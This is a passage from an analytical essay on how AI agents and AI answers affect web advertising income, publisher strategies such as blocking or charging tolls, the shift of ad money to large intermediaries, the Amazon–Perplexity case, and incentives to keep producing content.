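A single publisher can't impose such a fee on the whole market. In the model it can do nothing, block agents or charge them a toll for access, and its income in each case is

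doing nothing: sv(1 − a)

blocking: sv(1 − a)(1 − a(1 − λ)) − k

toll: sv(1 − a) + ½θa²s²

Here s is the site's share of all traffic, λ is the fraction of users who come back in person after the site blocks their agents, k is the cost of blocking, and θ measures how cheaply the site can collect tolls. The last term is the profit from the toll. A toll of τ brings in asτ and costs τ²/(2θ) to run, so the most profitable toll is τ = θas.

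Charging a toll is better for a site than doing nothing because it adds income without taking anything away. Blocking is worse than doing nothing because the site has to pay for it, loses some impressions and still sells the rest at the pooled price. Hasan therefore concludes that charging a toll is the only rational choice.

The model's tipping point depends on each site's fixed running cost, C. The market collapses at the agent share where even the most resilient site only just breaks even:

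largest value, across all sites, of [sv(1 − a) + ½θa²s² − C] = 0

For example, a site with s, v and θ all equal to 1 and a running cost of 0.7 fails without tolls when agents reach 30% of traffic. With tolls, it survives until about 37%. If its running cost were 0.4, it would never fail, because tolls alone would bring in 0.5 if every visitor were an agent. Hasan rules out such cases by assuming that no site can cover its running cost from tolls alone. Hasan then proves that a tipping point exists below 100% agent traffic, but the eventual collapse follows almost directly from that assumption.

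The tipping point also leaves out the traffic that surviving sites can gain when another site closes. Suppose two sites each have half the traffic, v is 1, neither charges tolls, and their running costs are 0.4 and 0.3. The first fails when agents reach 20% of traffic. If the second site's share of traffic stays at half, it fails at 40%. But if the first site's visitors move to the second, it can survive until agents reach 70%. The model therefore predicts complete collapse at too low a share of agent traffic, though readers would still have lost one of the two sites.

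### The loss comes from missing people

Now suppose advertisers could detect agents perfectly. They would pay v for each human impression and nothing for agent impressions. People generate a share 1 − a of the traffic, so publishers' total income would be v(1 − a), the same as when nobody could identify an agent. Publishers lose money in this model because fewer people visit, and better detection wouldn't change that.

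Hidden agents do change which sites get the advertising money. For example, two sites might each have a million impressions, with human impressions worth $4 per thousand.

| | Agents' share of impressions | Income if agents are hidden | Income if agents are identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10% | $2,800 | $3,600 |
| Site B | 50% | $2,800 | $2,000 |
| Both | 30% | $5,600 | $5,600 |

Pooling moves $800 from the site with more people to the site with more agents. Hasan's model omits even this effect, because every site in it has the same share of agents.

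The best fee is also v − m in both cases, since a reader who delegates takes away v whether or not anyone detects the agent. The problem is closer to ad blocking than to used cars, because people who block ads also get free pages without seeing the ads that fund them.

Pooling can still encourage bad behaviour. If Site A pays to remove agents from its traffic, most of the benefit goes to other sites through a higher average price. Akerlof describes the same weak incentive for sellers of good products. Site B, meanwhile, can make money by attracting more agents, as long as advertisers keep paying for them.

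The price falls much less than the formula suggests, because some agents fetch pages without loading advertisements and filters catch others. Suppose agents do 30% of the reading, half of their visits load advertisements, and filters catch 80% of those. The undetected agents then produce 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 impressions for every 0.70 that people produce. The pooled price is 0.70/0.73 of v, a fall of 4% instead of 30%. Publishers' total income still falls by 30%, because people read 30% fewer pages.

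Some advertisers have responded to bots by paying more per impression. PPC Land (2026) reports that clients of the media agency GoFish saw bot traffic rise by 80% in a year. Bots were getting onto their retargeting lists, which are used to show ads to people who have already visited an advertiser's site. The agency's adjustments raised the price per thousand impressions (CPM) by an average of 20%. If a sixth of the impressions had gone to bots and GoFish removed only those, a 20% rise would leave the cost per person unchanged (1 ÷ (5/6) = 1.2). This is one agency's experience, and narrower audiences tend to cost more anyway, but it shows prices rising for some advertisers rather than falling for all of them.

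### Agent visits that replace nobody

Hasan fixes total traffic at 1, so every extra agent visit removes one human visit. In the earlier example, where ten people out of 100 switched to an agent, agents made 85% of the requests, but human visits fell by only 10%. If a is 0.85, the formula implies that advertising income fell by 85%, when it should have fallen by 10%.

If people generate H impressions and agents generate A, the formulas become

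price = v × H ÷ (H + A)

total income = price × (H + A) = vH

Extra agent visits lower the price per impression but raise the number of impressions in the same proportion, so total income depends only on H. An agent that checks the price of shoes every hour therefore reduces publishers' advertising income only if its user would otherwise have looked in person. An AI service that answers from a stored copy may reduce H without adding to A.

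Published bot counts are therefore a poor substitute for *a*. In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify by purpose were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Weiss and colleagues. Those requests don't replace human visits.

Advertisers also may not know a, the share of impressions that agents generate, although the model assumes they do. The analyst Rudy Yang told Fortune (2026) that no provider can see activity across the entire web and that there is no standard way to measure bots. Mistakes about a could cost publishers more than pooling does. If agents generate 30% of impressions but advertisers believe the figure is 50%, they will pay publishers a total of 0.5v instead of 0.7v.

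An advertiser with better measurements could profit by outbidding the others, so such a mistake shouldn't last forever, but it could last long enough to force a small site to close. Exaggerated reports about bots are therefore a more realistic danger to the market than agents that nobody notices.

### What real unravelling would take

The market would unravel as Akerlof's does only if sites with mostly human readers left because the pooled price was too low for them. Hasan's model has no such sites. The following example adds them. It assumes three sites with equal traffic, each of which could earn 80% of its impressions' true value in some other way, such as through subscriptions.

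| Site | Agents' share | True value per 1,000 impressions | Earnings outside the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| B | 30% | $2.80 | $2.24 |
| C | 60% | $1.60 | $1.28 |

The pooled price starts at $2.80, the average of the three true values. Site A can earn $3.20 elsewhere, so it leaves. The price then falls to $2.20, the average for B and C. B can earn slightly more than that elsewhere, so it leaves too. Only C remains, selling impressions at $1.60.

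The market fails this way only if sites know what share of their visitors are agents and advertisers don't. But when an agentic browser looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome, a publisher may know little more than an advertiser does. If neither side knows the share, trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality, as in Akerlof's case where buyers and sellers have the same information.

Publishers sometimes exploit what they know about the impressions they sell. *Lemon Ads* (Balocco, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared publishers that sold only through open auctions, which any advertiser can enter, with publishers that also used invitation-only private marketplaces. Other things being equal, the publishers that used both sold impressions of significantly lower quality in the open auctions than those that used only open auctions. This is the kind of adverse selection Akerlof described,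 found in real advertising data, although the study isn't about agents. If publishers learn to recognise agents better than advertisers can, they could sell impressions from human readers to private buyers and those from agents in the open auctions.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, has a model in which the best sites do leave first, but for a different reason. Each site chooses whether to let an AI search engine's crawler in. An open site of quality q, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns q from search visitors if the engine takes none of them. A site that shuts the crawler out earns 0.6q − 0.1 from subscriptions and licences. When AI answers take 70% of the value, an open site earns only 0.3q, so every site with a quality above one third earns more by shutting the crawler out. Everyone can see each site's quality in this model, and Peyronnet notes that this isn't Akerlof's mechanism.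 The sites also leave the part of the web that crawlers can read, not the advertising market.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways to protect a market from lemons. In advertising, Google's credits for invalid traffic work roughly like a guarantee, a well-known newspaper's reputation like a brand name, and the Media Rating Council's accreditation like a licence.

These protections are far from complete. Adalytics found ads reaching even bots that identified themselves. In a Lunio survey cited by PPC Land, 75.6% of marketers said they lost money to bots, but only 5.3% used tools against invalid traffic. Still, buyers don't treat all sites as interchangeable. Digiday reported that one buyer left Salon after a warning about invalid traffic on the site. In a true lemons market, that buyer would have kept paying Salon the same price as other sites.

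### When blocking beats a toll

Hasan's ranking of the three strategies depends on the assumption that a site can't prove its visitors are people. Suppose v = 1, a = 0.3, the site's traffic share and tolling efficiency are both 1, and half of the blocked users come back in person. Blocking leaves the site with 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of its traffic, all of it human. At the pooled price of 0.7, the site earns 0.595. If it can prove that these visitors are people, it earns 0.85.

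| Strategy | Pooled price | Pooled price, but no ads billed for tolled agents | Human visitors proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Block agents (before costs) | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.850 |
| Charge a toll | 0.745 | 0.535 | 0.745 |

With proof, blocking is better than a toll as long as blocking costs less than 0.105. Before counting that cost, blocking would still be better if only a little over 15% of the blocked users returned.

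The middle column corrects Hasan's formula, in which a site charges an agent a toll but still bills advertisers for that agent's impressions. A site has to recognise an agent to charge it, and under industry rules advertisers shouldn't pay for ads shown to known bots. If the site stops billing for them and still gets only the pooled price for its human readers, its income is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.045 = 0.535, and a toll becomes the worst of the three choices. Records of paid tolls might, however, help the site prove which visitors were agents and so get a better price for the rest.

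Websites have difficulty proving that a visitor is human, because agents don't have to sign their requests. A law could help. Rijo (2026), in *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*, reports that 300 publishing executives went to Washington to support a bill that would make AI scraping bots identify themselves. Dishonest operators could ignore such a law, though large AI companies probably wouldn't.

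Blocking may also drive away people who never used an agent, which the model doesn't allow for. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top news publishers had used robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay out, starting in mid-2023. They compared publishers that had blocked with those that hadn't yet or never did, and found that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. A panel that recorded only human browsing also showed a fall of about 7%, though with less certainty, so the loss may not be only bot traffic. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that AI systems mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

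A 7% loss would reduce the 0.85 in the example to 0.79, which is still better than charging the toll. But if no blocked users came back, the site would have 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.65, less than if it had done nothing. The data also ends before May 2024 and covers publishers that blocked crawlers, few of which were carrying out tasks for a user. PPC Land (2026) reported that Cloudflare planned to start blocking agents by default in September 2026 on pages with ads, for domains new to its network, so some sites would block agents without having asked to.

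The toll adds proportionally less to a small site's income, because advertising income in the model grows in proportion to s, while toll income grows with s². In the example, the toll adds 6.4% to the income of a site with all the traffic. A site with 1% of the traffic and the same tolling efficiency would gain only 0.064%, though the toll still "strictly dominates" doing nothing.

### Would an AI company pay?

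Hasan assumes that a site's toll doesn't reduce the number of agents that visit it. An AI company compares the value of an answer that uses the site, B, with the value of its best alternative. It can use another source, worth B_alt, or fail to answer, which costs it C_F in reputation and lost users. The most it will pay is

τ_max = B − max(B_alt, −C_F)

Suppose an agent needs the methods section of a particular scientific paper, which is available from only one source. If the answer is worth 10 cents to the AI company and failing to provide it would cost the company 5 cents, the company would pay up to 15 cents. Now suppose the agent needs a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. If one site's recipe gives an answer worth 10 cents and another's gives one worth 9.9 cents, the company would pay at most a tenth of a cent for the better recipe, and nothing if the two were equally good. The assumption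 therefore suits a scientific journal much better than a typical recipe site or a newspaper repeating an agency report.

If every agent switched to another source, the site in the earlier example would have only its human visitors. At the pooled price it would earn 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, before the cost of the tolling system, compared with 0.7 if it had done nothing. Hasan acknowledges that tolls may no longer be the best strategy when AI companies can switch easily, and that more substitutes could appear over time.

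An AI company may also be able to get the same page without paying the site, by using a stored copy or buying the text from a third-party scraper, a company that collects and sells pages. Traffic from AI scrapers grew by 597% during 2025, according to HUMAN Security figures in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). When a scraper offers the same text for a tenth of a cent, the site can't charge much more, however distinctive its content is.

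There is little evidence of what AI companies would pay for individual pages. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tested pricing methods on 8,939 articles that AI crawlers had visited heavily. It assumed that crawlers would pay $0.004 for each recorded view, so an article with 100 views was worth 40 cents. But those views were free. If each visit cost money, a crawler that had fetched an article 100 times might fetch it once and keep a copy.

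## Is advertising money disappearing or moving to other companies?

Total spending on advertising is growing quickly, even though many websites are losing the visits that earned them a share of it. Nearly all the growth goes to social media, search engines and shops that sell advertising. AI companies now sell ads beside their answers too, but these make up less than 1% of the market. Agents that buy things without showing their users anything could shrink the market later, but the totals show little sign of this so far.

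### Where the growth went

WPP Media, which buys advertising space for large companies, expects global advertising revenue, excluding US political advertising, to rise by 11% in 2026 to about $1.3 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). The advisory firm Madison & Wall also forecasts 11% growth, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

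The first three rows below use WPP Media's figures. The commerce figures come from Faisal (2026), *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year*. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Channel | Revenue in 2026 | Growth | Increase over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $454 billion | 21.5% | $80 billion |
| Search, including AI search | $280 billion | 10.8% | $27 billion |
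| Commerce, mostly ads sold by retailers | $201 billion | 11.9% | $21 billion |
| Everything else | $381 billion | about 0% | about $2 billion |
| Total | $1,316 billion | 11% | $130 billion |

If these categories don't overlap, social media, search and commerce produced about 99% of the growth. "Everything else" includes television, radio, posters, print and ads on independent websites. Because WPP Media rounds the total growth to 11%, the change in this group could be anywhere from a 1% decline to nearly 2% growth. The first three rows total $935 billion, which is roughly a minimum for digital advertising because it excludes ads on independent websites.

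A flat total for "everything else" could combine growth on websites with a decline in print, or the reverse. The British figures are a little more specific. The Advertising Association and the research company WARC expect total advertising spending in Britain to grow by 9.9% in 2026, but they expect spending on national news brands and magazine brands, probably including print, to fall. In the survey of 13 British publishers described earlier, digital display advertising rose by about 5% in the first quarter. Most of the growth in advertising is clearly going to other companies, but it's less clear that publishers' income from web advertising is falling.

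A website can lose advertising revenue even as the advertising market grows, because advertisers can spend their money elsewhere. When agents replaced people in 300,000 visits to the hypothetical site, it lost $7,200 a month. The advertisers who had been paying that money can now spend it on Instagram or Google, or keep it.

These totals don't show that AI caused the shift. Social media was taking a growing share of advertising long before people used AI agents. WPP Media also credits AI investment with much of the market's strength, so neither the current growth nor a fall after the boom would show whether agents had destroyed advertising's value.

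### Selling ads beside an answer

Ben, the shopper in the earlier example, asked an assistant for a quiet coffee grinder under $150. The company that runs the assistant knows what he wants and roughly how much he will pay, and it can sell a grinder maker the ad space beside the answer he is reading. The reviewers whose work went into the answer can't make money by showing Ben ads, because he never opens their pages.

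The AI company doesn't necessarily earn what the reviewers lose. A visit to the hypothetical site brings in 2.4 cents from six ads. If Ben's assistant shows one ad instead, the AI company needs a CPM of $24 to earn the same amount. At a CPM of $10, it earns 1 cent, and advertisers have 1.4 cents left to spend elsewhere. If the answer replaces a dozen visits, the ad would need a CPM of $288 to match the reviewers' lost income.

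Google is in the best position to make this change because it already has the advertisers. According to Faisal, it confirmed in early December 2026 that its search ads appear inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. The ads must have started earlier, because WPP Media includes them in its forecast for all of 2026. Google also loses much less than websites do when people stop clicking on ordinary results, because those clicks earn it nothing directly. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced those clicks without measurably changing clicks on ads.

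WPP Media expects AI search ads to bring in $9.8 billion worldwide in 2026, or 3.5% of all search advertising. It expects $5.1 billion of that to come from China and $3.0 billion from the United States, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* (2026). The total covers ads in ChatGPT, AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI search products from the Chinese company Baidu.

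The Media Leader reports that much of the growth in AI search comes from budgets for traditional search. Money that moves from Google's ordinary results to its AI answers was never going to websites. Websites lose money because people read the answer and don't visit, so the AI company's gain mostly doesn't come from the publisher's loss.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It shows them mainly to users of the free version or the cheaper Go subscription, according to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. OpenAI has said it labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Advertisers can't see users' conversations.

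OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by 31 August ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

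These figures are annualised run rates, which project the income from a short period over a year. Faisal reports that OpenAI based the $3 billion on Cyber Monday alone. That means it earned about $8.2 million on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, compared with about $5.5 million a day before the holidays.

OpenAI's actual advertising income for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. If the run rate climbed steadily from zero in mid-February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in late November, then stayed between $2 billion and $3 billion, income for the year would be about $0.8–0.9 billion. That is less than a fifth of the $4.7 billion that WPP Media expects AI search ads to earn outside China. Google, which already dominated search, probably gets most of the rest and so benefits most from AI advertising outside China.

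Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. The company's total revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year would be about 4% of that. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so this would be at most about $2 a year per user.

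Advertisers may not keep spending at this rate. Several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Companies often try a new kind of advertising before they know whether it works, so early growth is weak evidence that it does. But the rate tripled by Cyber Monday, which would be surprising if most early buyers had given up.

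Anthropic took the opposite side in its first Super Bowl campaign, which focused on mocking OpenAI's plan to sell ads. The campaign isn't a binding promise to stay free of ads, but Anthropic can more easily do without them because many businesses pay to use its models. Perplexity blocked Time's ads from influencing its answers, as described earlier, but that doesn't mean it would refuse to sell its own ads.

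WPP Media expects AI search advertising to reach $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion in 2030. It also expects traditional search advertising to peak at $298.6 billion in 2028 and fall continuously to $249.9 billion by 2031. Traditional search would therefore still bring in more than $249.9 billion in 2030, making the combined total at least $370 billion, about a third more than all search advertising in 2026. On this forecast, AI search advertising would more than make up for the money traditional search loses. A forecast four years ahead for such a new product deserves little confidence, and this one assumes that people will still be looking at the answers.

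### Shops that sell advertising

Some online shops, such as Amazon, earn money from sales and also charge sellers for sponsored listings, which appear among the ordinary search results. WPP Media estimates that this kind of advertising, called retail media, overtook television advertising in 2025, and expects it to bring in about $196 billion worldwide in 2026.

AI agents can reduce a marketplace's advertising income without reducing its sales. Suppose 100 people search for a grinder on a large marketplace. Forty click on a sponsored listing, and each click costs the seller $1. Ten people buy a $100 grinder, and the marketplace keeps 15% as commission. It earns $150 from commission and $40 from advertising. If agents make the same ten purchases without clicking sponsored listings, the marketplace still earns the $150 but loses the $40.

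A shop that sells its own grinders and carries no advertising loses nothing when agents buy on people's behalf. If it makes $30 on each grinder, it earns $300 from ten sales whether people or agents place the orders. The following table compares these two businesses with the hypothetical website, using invented figures for 100 visits.

| Business | Income from people | Income from agents that buy as much | Loss |
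|---|---|---|---|
| Website funded by advertising | $2.40 | $0 | 100% |
| Marketplace with sponsored listings | $190 | $150 | 21% |
| Shop without advertising | $300 | $300 | 0% |

How much a marketplace actually loses depends on how agents treat sponsored listings. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the "sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a listing, but a better position on the page often more than made up for it. Sellers might therefore keep paying for the top row even if no person sees it. They would probably pay less for clicks from agents that open every listing to compare prices, because fewer of those clicks would lead to a sale.

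Agents aren't always good customers, even for shops that don't carry advertising. A person buying a coffee grinder might also pick up a bag of beans, while an agent told to buy a grinder probably won't. An agent can also check 20 shops' prices in the time a person takes to check two, which helps the cheapest shop and puts pressure on the others. United Airlines makes most of its money from selling flights but has banned AI agents from making bookings.

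WPP Media's research found that people are 4.4 times as likely to make a purchase when an AI agent helps them, according to Faisal. This doesn't show that agents create 4.4 times as many sales, because people may turn to an agent when they have already decided to buy something.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep out one of these agents, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

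The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's tool, Comet, "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the person using Comet, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

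The disagreement is about whether Perplexity itself visits a shop's website when a customer uses Comet. The maker of an ordinary browser isn't considered to visit the sites its customers open, and the court's reasoning treats Comet in much the same way, even though its assistant does the clicking. Amazon's view is that Perplexity is sending software that finds its own way around the shop and places orders, and that it should need Amazon's permission to do so.

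The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" and arguing that the judges had been wrong to lift the ban, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

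These rulings cover only the temporary ban. The lawsuit was still going ahead after the August decision, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026), so Amazon could still win. The court decided only that one claim under hacking law was likely to fail, so Rijo goes too far in writing that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Lifting the ban on Perplexity also doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in.

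The case is weak evidence about advertising. Amazon has an obvious financial reason to prefer shoppers who see its sponsored listings, but it doesn't need to have lost any advertising income to make a claim about unauthorised access. It might also object to Comet because of security, mistaken orders or the loss of customer data.

Amazon has its own shopping agents. In 2024 it released Rufus, an assistant that answers questions inside its shop, and in 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, which places orders on other companies' sites. An agent that Amazon controls can show sponsored products along with its advice, so Amazon can keep its advertising income even if people stop scrolling through search results. Amazon can't make Comet show those products, so it has a reason to welcome shopping by agent while fighting other companies' agents.

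### Two predictions about the money

One prediction is that income from attention will move to a few intermediaries, the companies whose screens people look at. The growth of social media and retail media fits this well, as does the fact that Google has kept its ad clicks while websites lose visits. ChatGPT's ads show that a new company can join this group within a year. But so far, the money has moved mainly to companies that were already large. AI search still earns only $9.8 billion, while social media's advertising income grew by about $80 billion in one year.

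The other prediction is that income from attention will shrink, because an agent can finish a task without showing anyone anything. ChatGPT's advertising income is poor evidence against this because it comes mostly from people who read answers. There is much less room for ads when a person says "buy me a grinder" and sees only a receipt. PitchBook estimates that agents handle only about 1% of the work people could give them, which suggests that this kind of shopping is still too rare to affect the market much.

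A small loss of this kind would not be noticeable in the totals. If agents had eliminated $5 billion of advertising in 2026, the market would have grown by 11% instead of 11.4%. WPP Media raised its forecast for the year by much more than that, from the 8.9% given in its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) to 11%. Figures for individual shops would be more useful. If agents placed more of a marketplace's orders and its advertising income per order fell, while prices and the number of listings stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence that advertising spending was shrinking.

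Whether advertising money disappears or moves depends largely on what the companies that run agents decide to sell. Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 on advertising for every grinder it sells at $110. If agents ignore ads and pick the cheapest good grinder, the manufacturer could stop advertising and charge $100. The buyer would save $10, and the advertising market would shrink. If the company running the agent instead charged the manufacturer $10 per order, that company would get the money and the buyer would still pay $110.

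OpenAI has promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. This rules out selling recommendations, but it doesn't obviously rule out a fee on completed orders. Such a fee might count as a sales commission rather than advertising, so official advertising totals could fall even if manufacturers paid intermediaries as much as before. Either way, the reviewers who tested the grinder wouldn't receive the $10.

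## What happens to the incentive to produce content?

If an assistant uses a review of coffee grinders and the reviewer earns nothing, the reviewer has less reason to test the next grinder. Every AI company benefits from new reviews, but no single company has much reason to pay for them.

Suppose a review costs $200 to produce and is worth $30 to each of ten AI companies. Together they gain $300, so the review is worth producing. But no company would pay $200 for a $30 benefit, and each can read the review for free if someone else pays. The reviewer bears the whole cost, so nobody will write the review if human visits bring in only $120.

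A single AI company with no rivals would gain the whole $300 and would have good reason to pay. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) suggests that a monopolist would avoid taking so many readers that producers gave up, while competing companies might not, but it leaves this idea for later research. Google, with about 90% of searches, comes closest to being such a monopolist. In the model in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), AI Overviews discourage good content, some users leave, and the search engine's long-term profit falls. Citing or paying creators can raise that profit, but a company worried about losing users to a rival this year may not wait for the gain.

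Joseph Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that AI is recreating a paradox he and Sanford Grossman described in 1980. If share prices instantly reflected everything anyone knew, an investor who paid to investigate a company couldn't profit from the findings. Nobody would then investigate, and prices would have no new information to reflect.

### Which pages stop first

A publisher who cares only about money produces a page if

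visits × income per visit + other income > cost of the page

The table applies this to four invented pages that earn 2.4 cents per visit from advertising, like the hypothetical site.

| Page | Cost | Income from visits before | Visits lost | Income from visits after | Other income | Still worth producing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten press release | $20 | $48 | 40% | $29 | $0 | Yes |
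| Test of ten grinders | $2,000 | $2,400 | 40% | $1,440 | $0 | No |
| Column by a popular writer | $300 | $360 | 5% | $342 | $0 | Yes |
| Council investigation with a grant | $3,000 | $480 | 40% | $288 | $3,000 | Yes |

The grinder test and the column have the same profit margin, and each could lose up to a sixth of its visits and still cover its costs. The grinder test loses more than that, because people who don't care who did the testing can get its result from a few sentences. People visit the column to read that particular writer, so it keeps enough visits to survive.

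Costly factual work without a loyal audience is likely to stop first. AI can make a press release even cheaper to rewrite, but somebody still has to buy and test ten grinders to write a review comparing them. High cost alone doesn't make a page vulnerable, since an expensive page can also be very profitable.

Pages that answer questions are particularly exposed to AI summaries. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and found that AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. At least half of the pages cited in the AI Overviews carried display advertising.

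Old pages can stay online long after new work stops, because their owners have already paid to produce them. A grinder test from 2024 costs almost nothing to keep online, but it leaves out every grinder released since. Readers and AI companies might not notice the lack of new work for a year or two.

### What continues, and who pays for it

Work that subscribers or taxpayers fund can continue with fewer visits, although subscriptions also depend on new readers finding the site. Fewer visits could also reduce donations. Pearce points out in *Who really pays to produce information?* that news organisations use visits to justify asking philanthropists for money.

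Enthusiasts don't need income from each page, but many want readers. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years, and PPC Land (2026) attributes its closure to AI Overviews. A volunteer who runs a site at a loss may stop once only software reads it.

Sellers have the strongest reason to keep writing. If a manufacturer spends $2,000 on a guide to grinders, and agents that read it bring 100 extra sales at a profit of $30 each, the manufacturer earns $3,000 from those sales even if no person visits its site. The guide may be accurate but probably won't recommend a competitor's grinder, even a better one.

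This could increase the promotional share of what agents read, even if sellers write nothing new. Suppose there are 60 independent pages about grinders and 40 from sellers. If 24 of the independent pages disappear, the sellers' share rises from 40% to 53% (40 ÷ 76). Sellers also have reason to write more, because agents are a new audience for them. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers who write specifically to earn citations in AI answers.

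Bandara and colleagues propose a "commissioned content economy", in which a person or organisation pays for AI-written pages and earns money when other people or agents use them. They want to add a cost that would discourage content farms, which publish AI-written articles for almost nothing. But a company can recover the commission through sales, an option that a disinterested sponsor lacks, so the proposal could favour promotional pages unless it also required disclosure.

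Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model a more extreme version of this problem, in which some producers publish falsehoods because they are cheaper than the truth. The untruthful share of new content is

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here ω is the share of readers who can recognise a falsehood, θ is the cost of a falsehood relative to the truth, and σ measures how strongly reading time responds to more information. If the term in square brackets exceeds 1, nobody publishes falsehoods. With ω at 0.6 and θ at 0.5, the term is 1.5. If AI lowers θ to 0.3, the term falls to 0.64, and with σ at 0.5 about 59% of new content is false. A similar shift towards promotion could occur because it is also cheaper than independent testing, although promotion isn't the same as lying.

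AI companies can counter the tilt by choosing better sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. An earlier study they cite, which used a cruder measure of credibility, found the opposite. We can't infer much from either result about product recommendations, where sellers have the most to gain.

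### How the loss of readers can feed on itself

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's main model, producers earn money only from visits, and the amount of new truthful information is

new information = [(1 − λ) × v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

λ is the share of reading time that goes through AI systems or other platforms instead of direct visits. v is the value that readers place on new information, c is the cost of producing it, and ε measures how quickly costs rise with output. Old information gradually loses its value, so producers must keep replacing it.

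A rise in λ always reduces production. It has a second effect because v and c depend on how much information already exists. For example, a reporter who can look up earlier stories about a stadium can write the next one more cheaply. If the stock of existing information becomes too small, new work becomes so expensive that production collapses.

With the numbers behind the paper's charts, raising λ from 20% to 40% lowers the long-run stock of information by about 19%. Once λ passes about 50%, the only stable outcome is no information at all. These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out subscriptions and public funding, so 50% isn't a forecast. The model still shows how a small further loss of readers can do much more damage than earlier losses of the same size.

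AI can also increase production in this model. It makes information easier to process, which makes new work easier to produce, but it also spreads each discovery faster, which lowers the reward for being first. Either effect can be larger. Even if the total stock of information shrinks, people may know more because AI lets each of them use more of it.

### Koren and colleagues' model of open-source software

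Open-source software is code that anyone can use and change for free. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, model what happens to it when AI agents choose and assemble the code on a user's behalf. Their main assumptions are:

- A developer pays to build a package before finding out how good it is, then publishes it only if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it.
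- The reward comes from people who use the package directly. They may read its documentation, report faults, or hire its developer. A person who uses the package through AI brings the developer nothing.
- Existing packages make new ones cheaper to build, so a decline in one year makes the next year's projects more expensive.

If only professional developers use AI, they build more cheaply and still receive the full reward from their users, but if ordinary users also switch to AI, that reward shrinks. The table applies the paper's formulas and preferred values to a case where AI handles 70% of use.

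| Outcome | Only developers use AI | Users also use AI |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, developers lose 70% of their reward per user, while AI lowers their costs by only about 12%, enough to offset a fall in the reward of about 11%. For as many projects to start as before, people who use a package through AI would have to bring its developer at least 84% as much as direct users do.

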